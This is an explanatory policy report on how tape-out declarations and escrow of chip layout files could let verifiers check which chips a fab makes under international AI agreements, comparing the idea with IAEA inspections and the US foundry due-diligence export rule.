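# Tape-out declaration and design-file escrow for verifying what chips a fab produces

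## How a chip design reaches the factory, and why inspectors would want the file

Tape-out declaration and design-file escrow are two linked measures for checking what a chip factory produces. At tape-out, a designer hands the finished layout of a chip to its manufacturer. Under a declaration rule, the designer would then tell a verifier what the design is, who designed it, which factory will make it and in what quantity. The verifier might be an international body, a pair of governments or a national agency. Under escrow, an agreed custodian would hold a copy of the layout file, which inspectors could later examine on stated conditions.

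Tape-out declarations and design-file escrow are part of a wider effort to design international agreements on AI that work by controlling the chips AI systems run on. Verifying such an agreement requires knowing which chips a factory makes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of measures that could support a halt, includes on-site inspections to confirm that a factory makes only authorised designs. Inspectors would need a list of those designs, which declarations would supply, and something to compare the factory's chips with, which the escrowed files would supply.

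### From circuit description to layout

In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its first processor for running AI models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into something a factory could build, and Celestica handled the boards and racks. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chip, Fortune (2026) reported. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs in factories called fabs.

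Engineers begin by describing the circuit in a specialised language, much as programmers write code. The description specifies where the chip stores data and what happens to that data at each tick of the chip's clock. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software, puts truly custom logic at only about 20 to 30 percent of the description in most modern systems-on-chip. The rest comes from earlier projects or from IP suppliers, which license ready-made circuit blocks. Arm, for example, sells processor cores, and Synopsys sells memory controllers. Broadcom supplies the parts that move information on and off the chip and also fine-tunes clients' designs for manufacturing, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

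At this stage the designer and its partner hold the fullest account of what the chip does, but licences and secrecy contracts limit what they may pass on. Because they share the design work, it is also unclear who counts as "the designer". A declaration rule would have to specify whether OpenAI or Broadcom is responsible for the statement.

Software next converts the description into a netlist, a map of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then places each gate on the chip and routes the wires. The gates come from a library of predrawn cells made for one manufacturing process. The designer gets the library and the rules for using it in the foundry's process design kit, which is confidential. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a chip cannot be fabricated without this kit. According to Wong and colleagues, even a foundry's closest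 customers learn only how its transistors behave electrically, not the temperatures and chemistries used to make them.

A layout is therefore specific to one process at one foundry. Tesla sent its AI5 car processor to both TSMC and Samsung, which are producing slightly different versions. Electrek's *Samsung’s Texas fab enters production for Tesla’s AI5 chip on 2nm* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's explanation that "they translate designs to physical form differently". A verifier would receive two files for what a buyer regards as one product.

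In one of the final checks before releasing the layout, the design team uses software to extract a netlist from the drawn shapes and compare it with the intended one, to confirm that the layout implements the right circuit. An inspector with the layout and the foundry's rule files could use the same routine extraction to recover the circuit's connections without seeing the original description. Working out the purpose of a circuit with many billions of transistors would still take skill and time.

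### What the layout file contains

The layout file describes each layer of the chip as a set of geometric shapes. These shapes define the transistor gates, the metal wires above them, and the vertical contacts that join one level to the next. An AI processor may have 19 metal layers, while a cheap phone chip has 10. Designers export the shapes in GDSII, a format from 1978, or in its successor, OASIS.

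Published figures for the file's size vary widely. Wong and colleagues call it a "multi-gigabyte blueprint", while Siemens, which sells design software, writes of full-chip GDSII files of hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes. Format explains part of the difference. *OASIS-based data preparation flows* (2004) reports an early trial in which OASIS files were on average more than ten times smaller than GDSII files. Even the largest of these files would fit on a few ordinary drives, so storage is no obstacle to escrow, though loading and analysing them takes longer than storing them.

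OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos 2026). OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 from the hiring of the first team members. A verifier who relied on tape-out declarations would not have learned of the chip until its design was complete.

The product also contains more than one die, or piece of patterned silicon, and each die has its own layout file and masks. The large computing die uses one version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and a smaller die for input and output uses another.

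### Masks, wafers and packages

A mask is a plate of quartz or glass that carries the pattern for one layer, and a fab uses it much as a photographer uses a negative. Light blurs and distorts the image at these dimensions, so before the mask is made, software bends the designer's shapes and adds tiny extra features to cancel the distortion. This step, part of mask-data preparation, makes the data much larger. Mutschler, writing when 28-nanometre chips were new, reported corrected files of hundreds of gigabytes, and terabytes for the generations after. Any scheme for registering files has to allow for the difference between the file at tape-out and the pattern on the mask.

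Some chipmakers run their own mask shops and others buy from independent ones. Photronics' *Form 10-K* for the year to October 2025 describes the work of one of the largest independents. The company receives circuit designs in confidence, converts them into pattern data, writes and etches each plate, inspects it for defects, and checks that it matches the customer's data. A mask shop therefore holds the full geometry of the layers it makes and already compares physical plates with a design file for quality control. It does not need the circuit description or an explanation of what the chip is for.

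Photronics sometimes has to deliver masks for the first several layers within 24 hours of receiving the data, and it ships much of its work within one day to three weeks. A verifier who wanted to examine a layout before any masks existed would have to do so almost immediately or have the power to delay the order.

Wong and colleagues estimate that the complete mask set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. A mistake can mean paying for new masks, and the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. For example, the revised version of the Jalapeño chip was already in the fab by August 2026.

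The optics of the printing machine limit how large a die can be. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* put the computing die at about 840 square millimetres, close to the limit. A designer who wants more silicon than one exposure can cover has to join several dies in one package. With the next generation of printing machines, which TSMC plans to use in volume from 2030, some designs will need exposures stitched together if they use today's 6-inch masks. TSMC (2026) and the machine maker ASML hope to remove that constraint with 12-inch masks, in production by 2033.

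In the fab, wafers pass through thousands of steps as machines print, etch and fill one layer after another. Estimates of how long this takes depend on where the clock starts and stops:

| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out to first silicon | 8–12 weeks, less for customers who pay for priority | Wong and colleagues |
| Wafer fabrication, industry average | about 12 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
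| Wafer fabrication, advanced processes | 14–20 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| Tape-out to finished chip | about six months | Reuters, 2025 |

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites the association's figures, and TechNode (2025) cites the Reuters figure. Jalapeño's schedule fits the longest of these intervals. By August 2026, nine months after tape-out, its engineers had worked with real silicon for only three months, which puts the first usable parts about six months after the file left the designer. A verifier would therefore usually have two months or more between a declaration and the first wafers, but a customer who pays for priority can shorten that by several weeks.

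The foundry now knows more than anyone else about the physical product: the layout, the recipe, the number of wafers and the share of dies that work. Scher writes that the leading manufacturers have "significant visibility into chip design". AWS's guide for chip companies, *Fabrication, packaging, and final product*, notes that the designer can normally see little or nothing of fabrication and packaging after sending the file.

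After fabrication, saws or lasers cut the wafer into dies. A packaging house mounts them on a base that provides their external connections, and test machines apply signal patterns that the design team prepared months earlier. Jalapeño's package joins the computing die, the input-output die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The packager is therefore the first party after the designer to have the whole processor, though it only needs to know each die's outline and contacts and which dies belong together, not the circuits inside.

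Chips may be packaged far from the fab, though sometimes by the same company. TSMC's Arizona plant has begun making dies for NVIDIA's GB300 AI processors, but they still fly to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips require, so a single firm may hold the layout, the wafer records and the packaging records.

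### Why counting wafers is not enough

An inspector who counted wafers at the fab door would learn little about what was on them, because the same machines, chemicals and blank wafers are used for very different products. The Arizona site that makes NVIDIA's dies also supplies 100 million chips a year to Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Apple's processors and Jalapeño both use TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes. The main difference between jobs is the set of masks used in the printing machine.

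A wafer count gives a ceiling on the number of AI chips a fab could have made. By area alone, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 84 dies of Jalapeño's size, though fewer in practice because the round edge wastes space and defects spoil some dies. Ten thousand wafers could thus hold up to 840,000 large AI dies, or they could hold no AI chips and around seven million phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. An agreement that capped AI chips by capping wafers would have to assume that every wafer held AI chips, and would therefore restrict the phone industry too.

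A wafer's appearance can partly narrow down what kind of chip it holds. Tom's Hardware worked out the size of the Jalapeño die from publicity photographs by comparing it with the memory stacks beside it, and saw a regular pattern of repeated columns typical of AI accelerators. It could not tell what kind of computing circuit the columns contained. An inspector with a microscope would see more than those poor photographs showed, but the exercise suggests that a very large, repetitive die is grounds for suspicion, while a smaller or less regular one could still be an AI accelerator.

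Uranium is easier to verify than chips because instruments can directly measure its enrichment level, the share of the isotope uranium-235. That level indicates a good deal about possible use, since most power reactors run on fuel below 5 percent, while weapons material is typically around 90. Nuclear inspectors can therefore test a state's declarations by measuring the material on site, a method that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes as central to their work. No comparable measurement exists for a wafer, because AI chips and phone chips are both mostly silicon and metal and differ in how the fab has arranged them.

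A verifier then has to establish whether every design the fab is making has been declared, whether each declaration is true, and whether the wafers match the designs on file. An escrowed layout helps with the last two, since an examiner can compare it with what the designer declared and what the fab produced. It does not reveal a design that nobody registered, and that gap can be serious. Baker recounts that a nuclear inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to a weapon.

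Tape-out appeals to people who design verification schemes because a fab cannot print a chip in volume without masks, and no mask shop can make production masks without a layout. Even a secret project must eventually give a mask maker a complete file. Mask makers at the leading edge serve very few manufacturers; Scher gives TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples. A hidden second mask set would also be expensive, though a state could afford one. Some manufacturers, such as Intel and Samsung, also design chips, and their layouts may never leave the company. A rule triggered when a designer sends a file to an outside foundry would miss those layouts, so these firms would have to declare a design when its masks are made.

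## What proposals for AI agreements ask designers and fabs to declare

Most published plans for verifying AI agreements would send inspectors into chip factories, and some would also have governments report the AI chips those factories make. The plans cover chip designs in much less detail.

### Inspecting fabs and counting chips

Baker sketches one such system, adapted from nuclear arms control. States would give an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of their advanced AI chips, and a list of the machines that make such chips. At the fabs, inspectors would fit instruments to those machines to measure output. They would also look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the site. Baker offers the system as evidence that methods with a good record in arms control could work for chips, not as a policy suggestion.

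Baker's list for fabs includes "design information verification", a term from nuclear inspections that refers to the design of the building. Inspectors would compare a fab with its floor plan to find secret rooms, but would not check chip designs as part of this step. Governments would report technical details only for AI chips, so a government that passed off AI chips as ordinary ones would leave them out of its report.

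Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want inspectors to establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind. Inspectors could estimate the fab's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The type of machine would indicate how advanced the chips could be. Like a wafer count, these measures would not distinguish AI processors from phone processors. Wasil and colleagues give hidden manufacturing capacity as an example of evasion. A register of designs would address a different kind of evasion, in which a fab makes undeclared products on declared production lines.

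*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed legal text, a draft treaty. The treaty would require monitoring of every new AI chip from fabrication until installation in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would have to stop where monitoring was not possible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to future annexes.

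Those annexes would be hard to write. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say it is difficult to discern a chip's function from its outward characteristics. They also say AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, because AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI. Both statements can be true at different points in production. The memory joins the processor only at the packaging house, and the matrix circuits lie under many layers of metal. Before packaging, an inspector would most easily find the matrix circuits and the memory connections in the layout file.

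Two other proposals come closer to registering designs. The catalogue *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests inspecting fabs for authorised designs but does not explain how a designer would obtain authorisation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stricter control, mainly for security processors that would work alongside AI chips and enforce the terms of an agreement. Overseers could lock manufacturing machines to a single design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine to make anything else. That might suit a fab with one product, but at a foundry with hundreds of customers the representative would face constant requests and would still need some way of knowing what each design was.

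### Reviewing a design and registering a design

Several of these proposals do call for inspectors to examine chip designs, but for another purpose. An agreement might rely on governance mechanisms built into chips, such as circuits that report a chip's location or stop it from running without a licence, and inspectors would need to confirm that these were present and worked.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that international inspectors check chip designs for backdoors and test a few randomly selected chips. A few experts from each country might do this under strict information security, repeating their tests at several stages of design. Wasil and colleagues propose taking sample chips, perhaps half-finished, from the production line to look for the required circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)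 distinguishes two checks that such a review must make: whether the manufactured hardware matches its claimed design, and whether that design is free of backdoors.

A review of this kind requires detailed information about a few designs, all of them openly AI chips. The reviewers would probably need the original circuit description and help from the engineers who wrote it. They might catch a faulty licensing circuit in a declared AI chip, but they would never see an AI chip that its maker had declared as a network switch. Registration covers every design a fab makes, including phone and car chips, because any of them could be an AI chip under a false name. It requires much less information about each design, since the verifier could start with a page of facts and turn to the layout only when something looked wrong.

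The registers in these proposals also don't cover chip designs. Scher and Thiergart would register production facilities. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a registry of finished AI chips and their owners.

None of these inspection and registry measures includes escrow of the layout file. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues for neutral third-party verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing, both of which an escrow system could use. The full scheme of declaration and escrow is therefore assembled from a list of authorised designs, expert access to design data, a neutral body to hold that data, and notice periods like those in the draft treaty. Its fields, deadlines and exemptions are still undecided.

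### Early design information in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has long collected facility designs in advance. Its original rule required states to submit the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material entered it. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency's board adopted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1. A state under this rule must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction.

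Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it would return to the old one. In 2009 it told the IAEA about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow, shortly before Western governments made the plant public. Iran argued that it had met the old rule's 180-day deadline, but the agency held that a state could not drop the modified rule on its own. A late deadline lets a government build most of a plant in secret and still claim to have complied.

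Inspectors check the submitted design on site during and after construction. According to Baker, they rely mostly on their eyes, simple length-measuring tools and satellite images, and sometimes use equipment that can detect altered or hidden rooms. The checks help the agency plan its inspections and ensure that a building's layout does not make cheating easy. Tape-out declarations could also help inspectors plan, by listing the mask sets and products to expect at each fab.

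A detailed false statement is also easier to catch than a vague one, and this benefit carries over to chip declarations. Baker gives the example of Syria, which bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. A designer that declared an AI processor as a network switch would similarly have to keep its story consistent with the memory it ordered, the package it chose and the customers it supplied.

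The timing matches less closely, because a declaration at tape-out comes when the design is already complete. That is more like the old 180-day rule than modified Code 3.1. A closer equivalent of the modified rule would require notice when a company commits money to a design, which for OpenAI's Jalapeño would have been at least nine months before tape-out. The draft treaty restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and a verifier enforcing that restriction would want the earlier notice. However, the register would then fill with projects that changed or never reached a fab.

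The number of designs is a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues say the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and Baker cites about 2,900 inspections a year. TSMC alone makes more than 10,000 different products for around 500 customers. Many are old designs that a verifier could register once, but new and revised ones arrive all the time, and an inspector can't check a chip simply by measuring its dimensions.

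Inspectors would have to sample, and sampling wafers would work better than sampling registered designs, because a violator usually needs to make many chips. If one of 1,000 registered designs were false, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have a 2 percent chance of picking it. If that design accounted for 5 percent of the fab's wafers, a random draw of 50 wafers would include at least one made from it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, though the inspector would still have to recognise the design as false.

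A chip layout is also more sensitive than most floor plans. A reactor's floor plan shows where a state handles regulated material, but a layout file describes the product itself in enough detail to help a competitor copy it.

### A specimen declaration

The following declaration is an illustration. The chip and the companies are invented, and no agreement uses the form.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
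|---|---|
| Number and revision | 00418, revision A |
| Design owner and partners | Company A (owner), Company B (layout) |
| Foundry, fab and process | Foundry C, fab 2, 3-nanometre process |
| Mask maker | Foundry C's own mask shop |
| Die size | 24 × 30 mm, or 720 mm² |
| Approximated transistor count | 144 billion |
| Function | Runs AI models in data centres |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 2,000 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations per second |
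| Memory | Six stacks of high-bandwidth memory |
| Links to other chips | Direct links to eight identical processors |
| Other dies in the package | One input-output die, declaration 00419 |
| Packaging house | Company D |
| Third-party IP | Processor cores from Company E, memory controllers from Company F |
| Planned quantity | 5,000 wafers over 12 months |
| Commitment to the layout file | Added on the day of tape-out |

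The transistor count follows the US foundry due-diligence rule, which multiplies the transistor density a process allows (200 million per square millimetre in this example) by the die area.

A verifier could use the arithmetic speed and the planned quantity to estimate how much AI computing power the order represents. The draft treaty measures capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an NVIDIA AI processor. Its formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and multiplies the result by the number of bits in each input. The specimen chip scores 2 × 2,000 × 8 = 32,000, about twice the H100's 15,824. A 300-millimetre wafer has room, by area, for at most 98 of these dies, so 5,000 wafers could yield up to 490,000 processors, or about 990,000 H100-equivalents, before losses to defects and the wafer's round edge. The draft treaty would require any cluster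 with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The company that contracts with the foundry would file the declaration, and the design owner, if different, would countersign. This makes one company clearly responsible when several have shared the design work, as OpenAI and Broadcom did. The foundry would separately report every layout file it accepted. If a customer failed to declare a design, the verifier would see a file with no matching declaration, unless the foundry also hid the file. Companies that make their own chips would file before ordering masks.

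Deadlines could follow the draft treaty, which requires 14 days' notice before a transfer of AI chips and an updated register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. A designer could submit the description 14 days before the planned tape-out and update the quantities every 90 days. The designer could submit the commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the file's contents without revealing them, only at tape-out, because engineers may change the layout until then. Mask makers would need a receipt number from the verifier before starting work. Since they sometimes deliver the first masks within 24 hours, the verifier's system would have to issue receipts automatically.

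A respin would keep its declaration number and become revision B. Before anyone made the replacement masks, the company would list the changed layers, explain why they changed and supply a new commitment. Even a change to one layer would require this, because a small wiring change can switch on a block of circuits that was inactive in the previous version. If the revision altered the declared function, speed, memory or links, the company would have to file a new declaration.

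Cancelled designs need a rule because masks can outlast the project. Under the draft treaty, broken or surplus AI chips still count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. The same rule could apply to mask sets. A company that cancelled a design before mask-making would withdraw the declaration, and the verifier would keep the entry on record. If masks existed, the declaration would stay active until an inspector confirmed their destruction or sealed them in storage.

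### How much to disclose

The same form could support three levels of disclosure: the description alone, the description with a commitment, or both with the full layout file in escrow. Suppose a company declares a chip as a network switch, and a year later an inspector finds a packaging house attaching high-bandwidth memory to it.

With only the description, the verifier could ask the company for an explanation and compare it with purchase orders and shipping records. The company could also offer a layout file showing an innocent switch, but the verifier could not tell whether that was the file sent to the foundry.

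A commitment would prevent that substitution, since only the original file would match the recorded value. Harack and colleagues note that commitments can also limit what a party has to reveal, because the party can commit to many pieces of data separately and let the verifier choose a small fraction to inspect. But the company would still hold the file and could refuse to produce it or claim to have lost it. Baker observes that governments in nuclear cases have sometimes declined to answer the IAEA's questions, which suggests that a credible cover story is hard to invent. A refusal would be grounds for further inspection, though it would not prove that the chip was an AI processor.

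With escrow, a custodian could open the file under the agreed conditions even if the company refused to cooperate or had gone out of business. Examiners could then look directly for matrix circuits and memory connections. They would still have to show that the chips matched the file, which would probably mean destroying some of the chips. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a leading-edge chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers.

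Escrow would also meet the most resistance. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" from companies and governments against any mutual verification of advanced chipmaking that exposes trade secrets. They point out that firms such as TSMC and NVIDIA owe their lead partly to those secrets, and that their home governments would see a leak as an economic and even military risk. An archive of layout files would be an obvious target for spies, even if well guarded.

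A registration system could reserve escrow for the designs that matter most to an AI agreement, much as Ilhan and colleagues recommend stronger assurance for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Commitments take little enough effort that the system could still require them for every design on an advanced process. But a company hiding an AI chip would describe it as something less important to avoid escrow. The process and die size would be safer criteria for escrow than the declared function, because the foundry can confirm both without knowing what the chip is for.

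## The United States foundry due-diligence rule as a working declaration system

United States export law already makes chip factories account for some of the designs they manufacture. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued what lawyers call the foundry due-diligence rule. It requires a foundry to treat an advanced logic chip as an AI chip unless a party BIS accepts vouches for it, and to report some of its sales every quarter. This is the closest system in force to tape-out declaration, though it has the narrower aim of keeping AI chips away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

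The rule applies to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign chips that depend on American technology, software or tools. BIS (2025) holds that all production of advanced chips depends on them.

### The presumption that a chip is for AI

US export controls define an AI chip mainly by its arithmetic speed. The measure, total processing performance, uses the same formula as the draft treaty's H100-equivalents. A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density (the score divided by the die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. NVIDIA's H100 scores 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

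Before 2025, foundries relied largely on their customers' figures for a chip's speed and watched for warning signs. Under guidance from October 2023, they were to treat any product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory as suspicious. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the speed limits, and that customers might misstate their chips' performance. A few months before the new rule, a chip matching one that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor.

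The 2025 rule reversed the default. A foundry or packaging house exporting a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process must presume that the chip belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The same presumption covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. It therefore applies to a phone processor as well as a data-centre accelerator. If the foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it must follow every licensing requirement for AI chips.

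Only foundries and packaging houses have to make this presumption. A phone maker that later exports a finished handset does not have to prove again that the processor inside is harmless.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

A foundry can rely on a chip designer's own figures if the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status. The foundry obtains a datasheet or another statement of the chip's processing performance and performance density. If the figures show that the chip falls outside category 3A090.a, the presumption that it belongs in that category no longer applies. The January 2025 list of approved designers names 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Broadcom and MediaTek. It does not name OpenAI, so the treatment of a chip that OpenAI designs with a listed company could depend on which of them counts as the designer.

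A company that wants to join the list applies to a committee of government agencies, which considers its compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent misuse. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo cannot join. The application resembles a declaration of designs because, according to BIS, the company must list the advanced logic chips it expects to design, with their technical specifications and intended uses, and promptly report any significant change. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Some of the listed chips may not exist yet, so BIS can learn of them earlier than it would from a declaration at tape-out. BIS does not ask for the layout file or a commitment to it.

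Designers that are not on the list can also use their own figures if they have authorised status. To qualify, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of partner countries, and must not have an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes to BIS.

A foundry can also clear a chip without the designer's figures by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attesting that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. Because the foundry does the packaging, it knows which dies go in without relying on the customer.

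If another company does the packaging, it can make the same statement if it is one of 24 approved packaging houses. The list includes the specialists Amkor and ASE as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. However, wafers leave the fab before anyone has built the package, so a foundry that exports them has to rely on a statement about a future product. If the customer later added a die to the package or sent some of the wafers elsewhere, a statement made in good faith would become false.

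A large network-switch chip would exceed the transistor limit whatever its purpose, and only the designer's figures could clear it. For such chips, BIS trusts an approved designer to report what the chip can do, which is what a dishonest declaration would misstate.

### Estimating transistors from area

The agency's formula for a die needs only two numbers:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

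Transistor density here means the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, whether or not the designer used all the space. At an assumed density of 100 million, a die must be smaller than 300 square millimetres to stay below the limit of 30 billion transistors. At the 200 million assumed for the specimen declaration, it must be smaller than 150 square millimetres. The specimen chip has 144 billion transistors, nearly five times the limit. If a package holds several advanced logic dies, the limit applies to their combined transistor count.

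A fixed limit catches smaller chips as processes improve. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres would count as 20 billion transistors at a density of 200 million per square millimetre, but at 300 million it would reach the limit without having grown at all. The rule allows some room for this by raising the limit in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory:

| Year in which the export is completed | Limit with high-bandwidth memory | Limit without it |
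|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no higher limit named |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

Under a literal reading, the limit for packages without this memory would rise in 2027, fall back in 2028 and rise again in 2029. The agency probably meant the 35 billion figure to last for two years, but the explanation published with the rule has the same gap as the legal text. A more confusing apparent slip is that, under the regulation's summary paragraph, foundries must keep presuming that a chip is for AI when its package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, whereas the agency's explanation refers to packages that exceed the limit. The rules for a register of chip designs would need clearer drafting, since companies would plan products costing hundreds of millions of dollars around the thresholds.

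BIS acknowledges that multiplying transistor density by die area may give a figure well above the true count. For a die near the limit, the foundry may instead use standard design-verification software to count the transistors in the layout file. A chip with a lot of empty space or loosely packed circuits could fall under the limit by this method.

The count still includes transistors that do no computing. Chip layouts commonly contain dummy transistors, which fill gaps so that the fab's etching and polishing steps work evenly across the wafer. The agency tells foundries to count "both active and passive" transistors, which appears to include the dummies. A die with 28 billion working transistors and 3 billion dummies would then fail, although the dummies add nothing to its speed. A foundry could identify the dummies in the file and exclude them, but a customer would then have an incentive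 to disguise working circuits as filler.

A low transistor count also does not guarantee a slow chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a smaller chip with the same ratio of arithmetic speed to transistors would reach the performance limit of 4,800 with about 24 billion, few enough to pass the transistor test. A real chip would not scale down quite this neatly, because memory controllers and other supporting circuits do not shrink in proportion. Still, the calculation casts doubt on the agency's view that a package below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

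### What foundries ask and what they report

For each authorised designer, the foundry completes a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, mostly about the company's identity and behaviour. The foundry records whether the designer lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility or has senior managers in common with a company on a US government screening list. It also checks for a parent company in an embargoed country, an order too large for the company's size, an unusually high price and payments from third parties with no other role in the deal. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", that answer is a red flag and the foundry must investigate further before going ahead.

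The form might expose a shell company with no engineers, but an established designer with a real office and a plausible order could pass it while lying about the chip. The foundry must ask about end users and end uses and note any refusal to answer, but the form does not require it to compare the answers with the circuits in the layout.

The completed form goes to BIS with a quarterly report, which contains:

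- the designer's name, address and contact person
- the foundry's name and address
- the designer, product name and any known model number of each type of chip that falls, or presumptively falls, in category 3A090.a
- the quantity of each type that the foundry sold to the designer during the quarter

These items match a few lines of the specimen declaration in the previous section. The required list omits the die size, the manufacturing process, the packaging house, the third-party IP and any value that would tie the entry to a particular layout file. If a designer replaced a chip with a faster version under the same product name, the change would not appear in the report.

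The reports also arrive late. Each covers three months and is due 30 days after the period ends, so a chip that a foundry ships on 1 May need not be reported until 30 August. By then the foundry may have had the design for most of a year. That may be soon enough to investigate a suspicious buyer, but a verifier who wanted to keep an unauthorised design out of production would need the information before mask-making.

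The system takes little work to run. BIS placed the duty to report on foundries because only a few foundries can make the chips covered by the rule, and each deals with many designers and packaging houses. BIS estimated that its new requests and reports would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. It separately expected 375 more licence applications a year. A tape-out register would take more work, since it would cover more designs and require more information about each.

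### Why the agency did not rely on design files

BIS considered whether foundries could use layout files to check their customers' claims, and saw two difficulties. Contracts might forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential information, including the design file, and a foundry allowed to analyse the file might still struggle to work out the chip's performance from it. BIS therefore chose the process node, which a foundry can verify immediately, and the transistor count, which it can confirm with the packaging house.

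Contracts are the easier problem for an AI agreement to solve. Governments could require foundry contracts to permit certain checks, or give a verifier its own right to examine files, as an escrow system would. Designers would object, but contracts are a legal obstacle that the parties to an agreement could remove.

Judging a chip's performance would remain a technical problem. Peak arithmetic speed depends on how many multiplier circuits the chip has and how fast they run. An examiner would have to find the multipliers among billions of transistors and estimate their speed using the foundry's confidential models. Export controls make this especially demanding because chips that score 4,790 and 4,810 can fall under different rules.

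An examiner under an AI agreement might not need such precision. Large arrays of multipliers in a chip declared as a network switch would justify an inspection even if nobody could calculate the exact score. The agency's objection therefore applies more strongly to using layout files to classify every chip than to opening a file when other evidence has raised doubts.

### The changes of 2026

Under the 2025 rule, a designer outside the approved list could hold authorised status after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approval, and that status would lapse 180 days after it applied. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. The agency wanted more time for companies to apply and for itself to process the applications, and it expected the extension to lead to 20 more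 approved designers. A company that applies on the last day can keep authorised status until 29 June 2027.

A much larger change came on 19 November, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Most of this interim rule concerns data centres abroad that supply computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, but one part amends the presumption for foundries and packaging houses. It leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is located in a place where AI chips require a US export licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is.

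In practice, such designers can no longer clear a chip through a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging house. Chinese designers were never eligible for approval, so their advanced chips now need a licence unless an exception applies. The amendment may also affect designers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which are on the list of places where AI chips require a licence. Under the 2025 criteria, an independent Singaporean company could still seek approval, but a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary could not.

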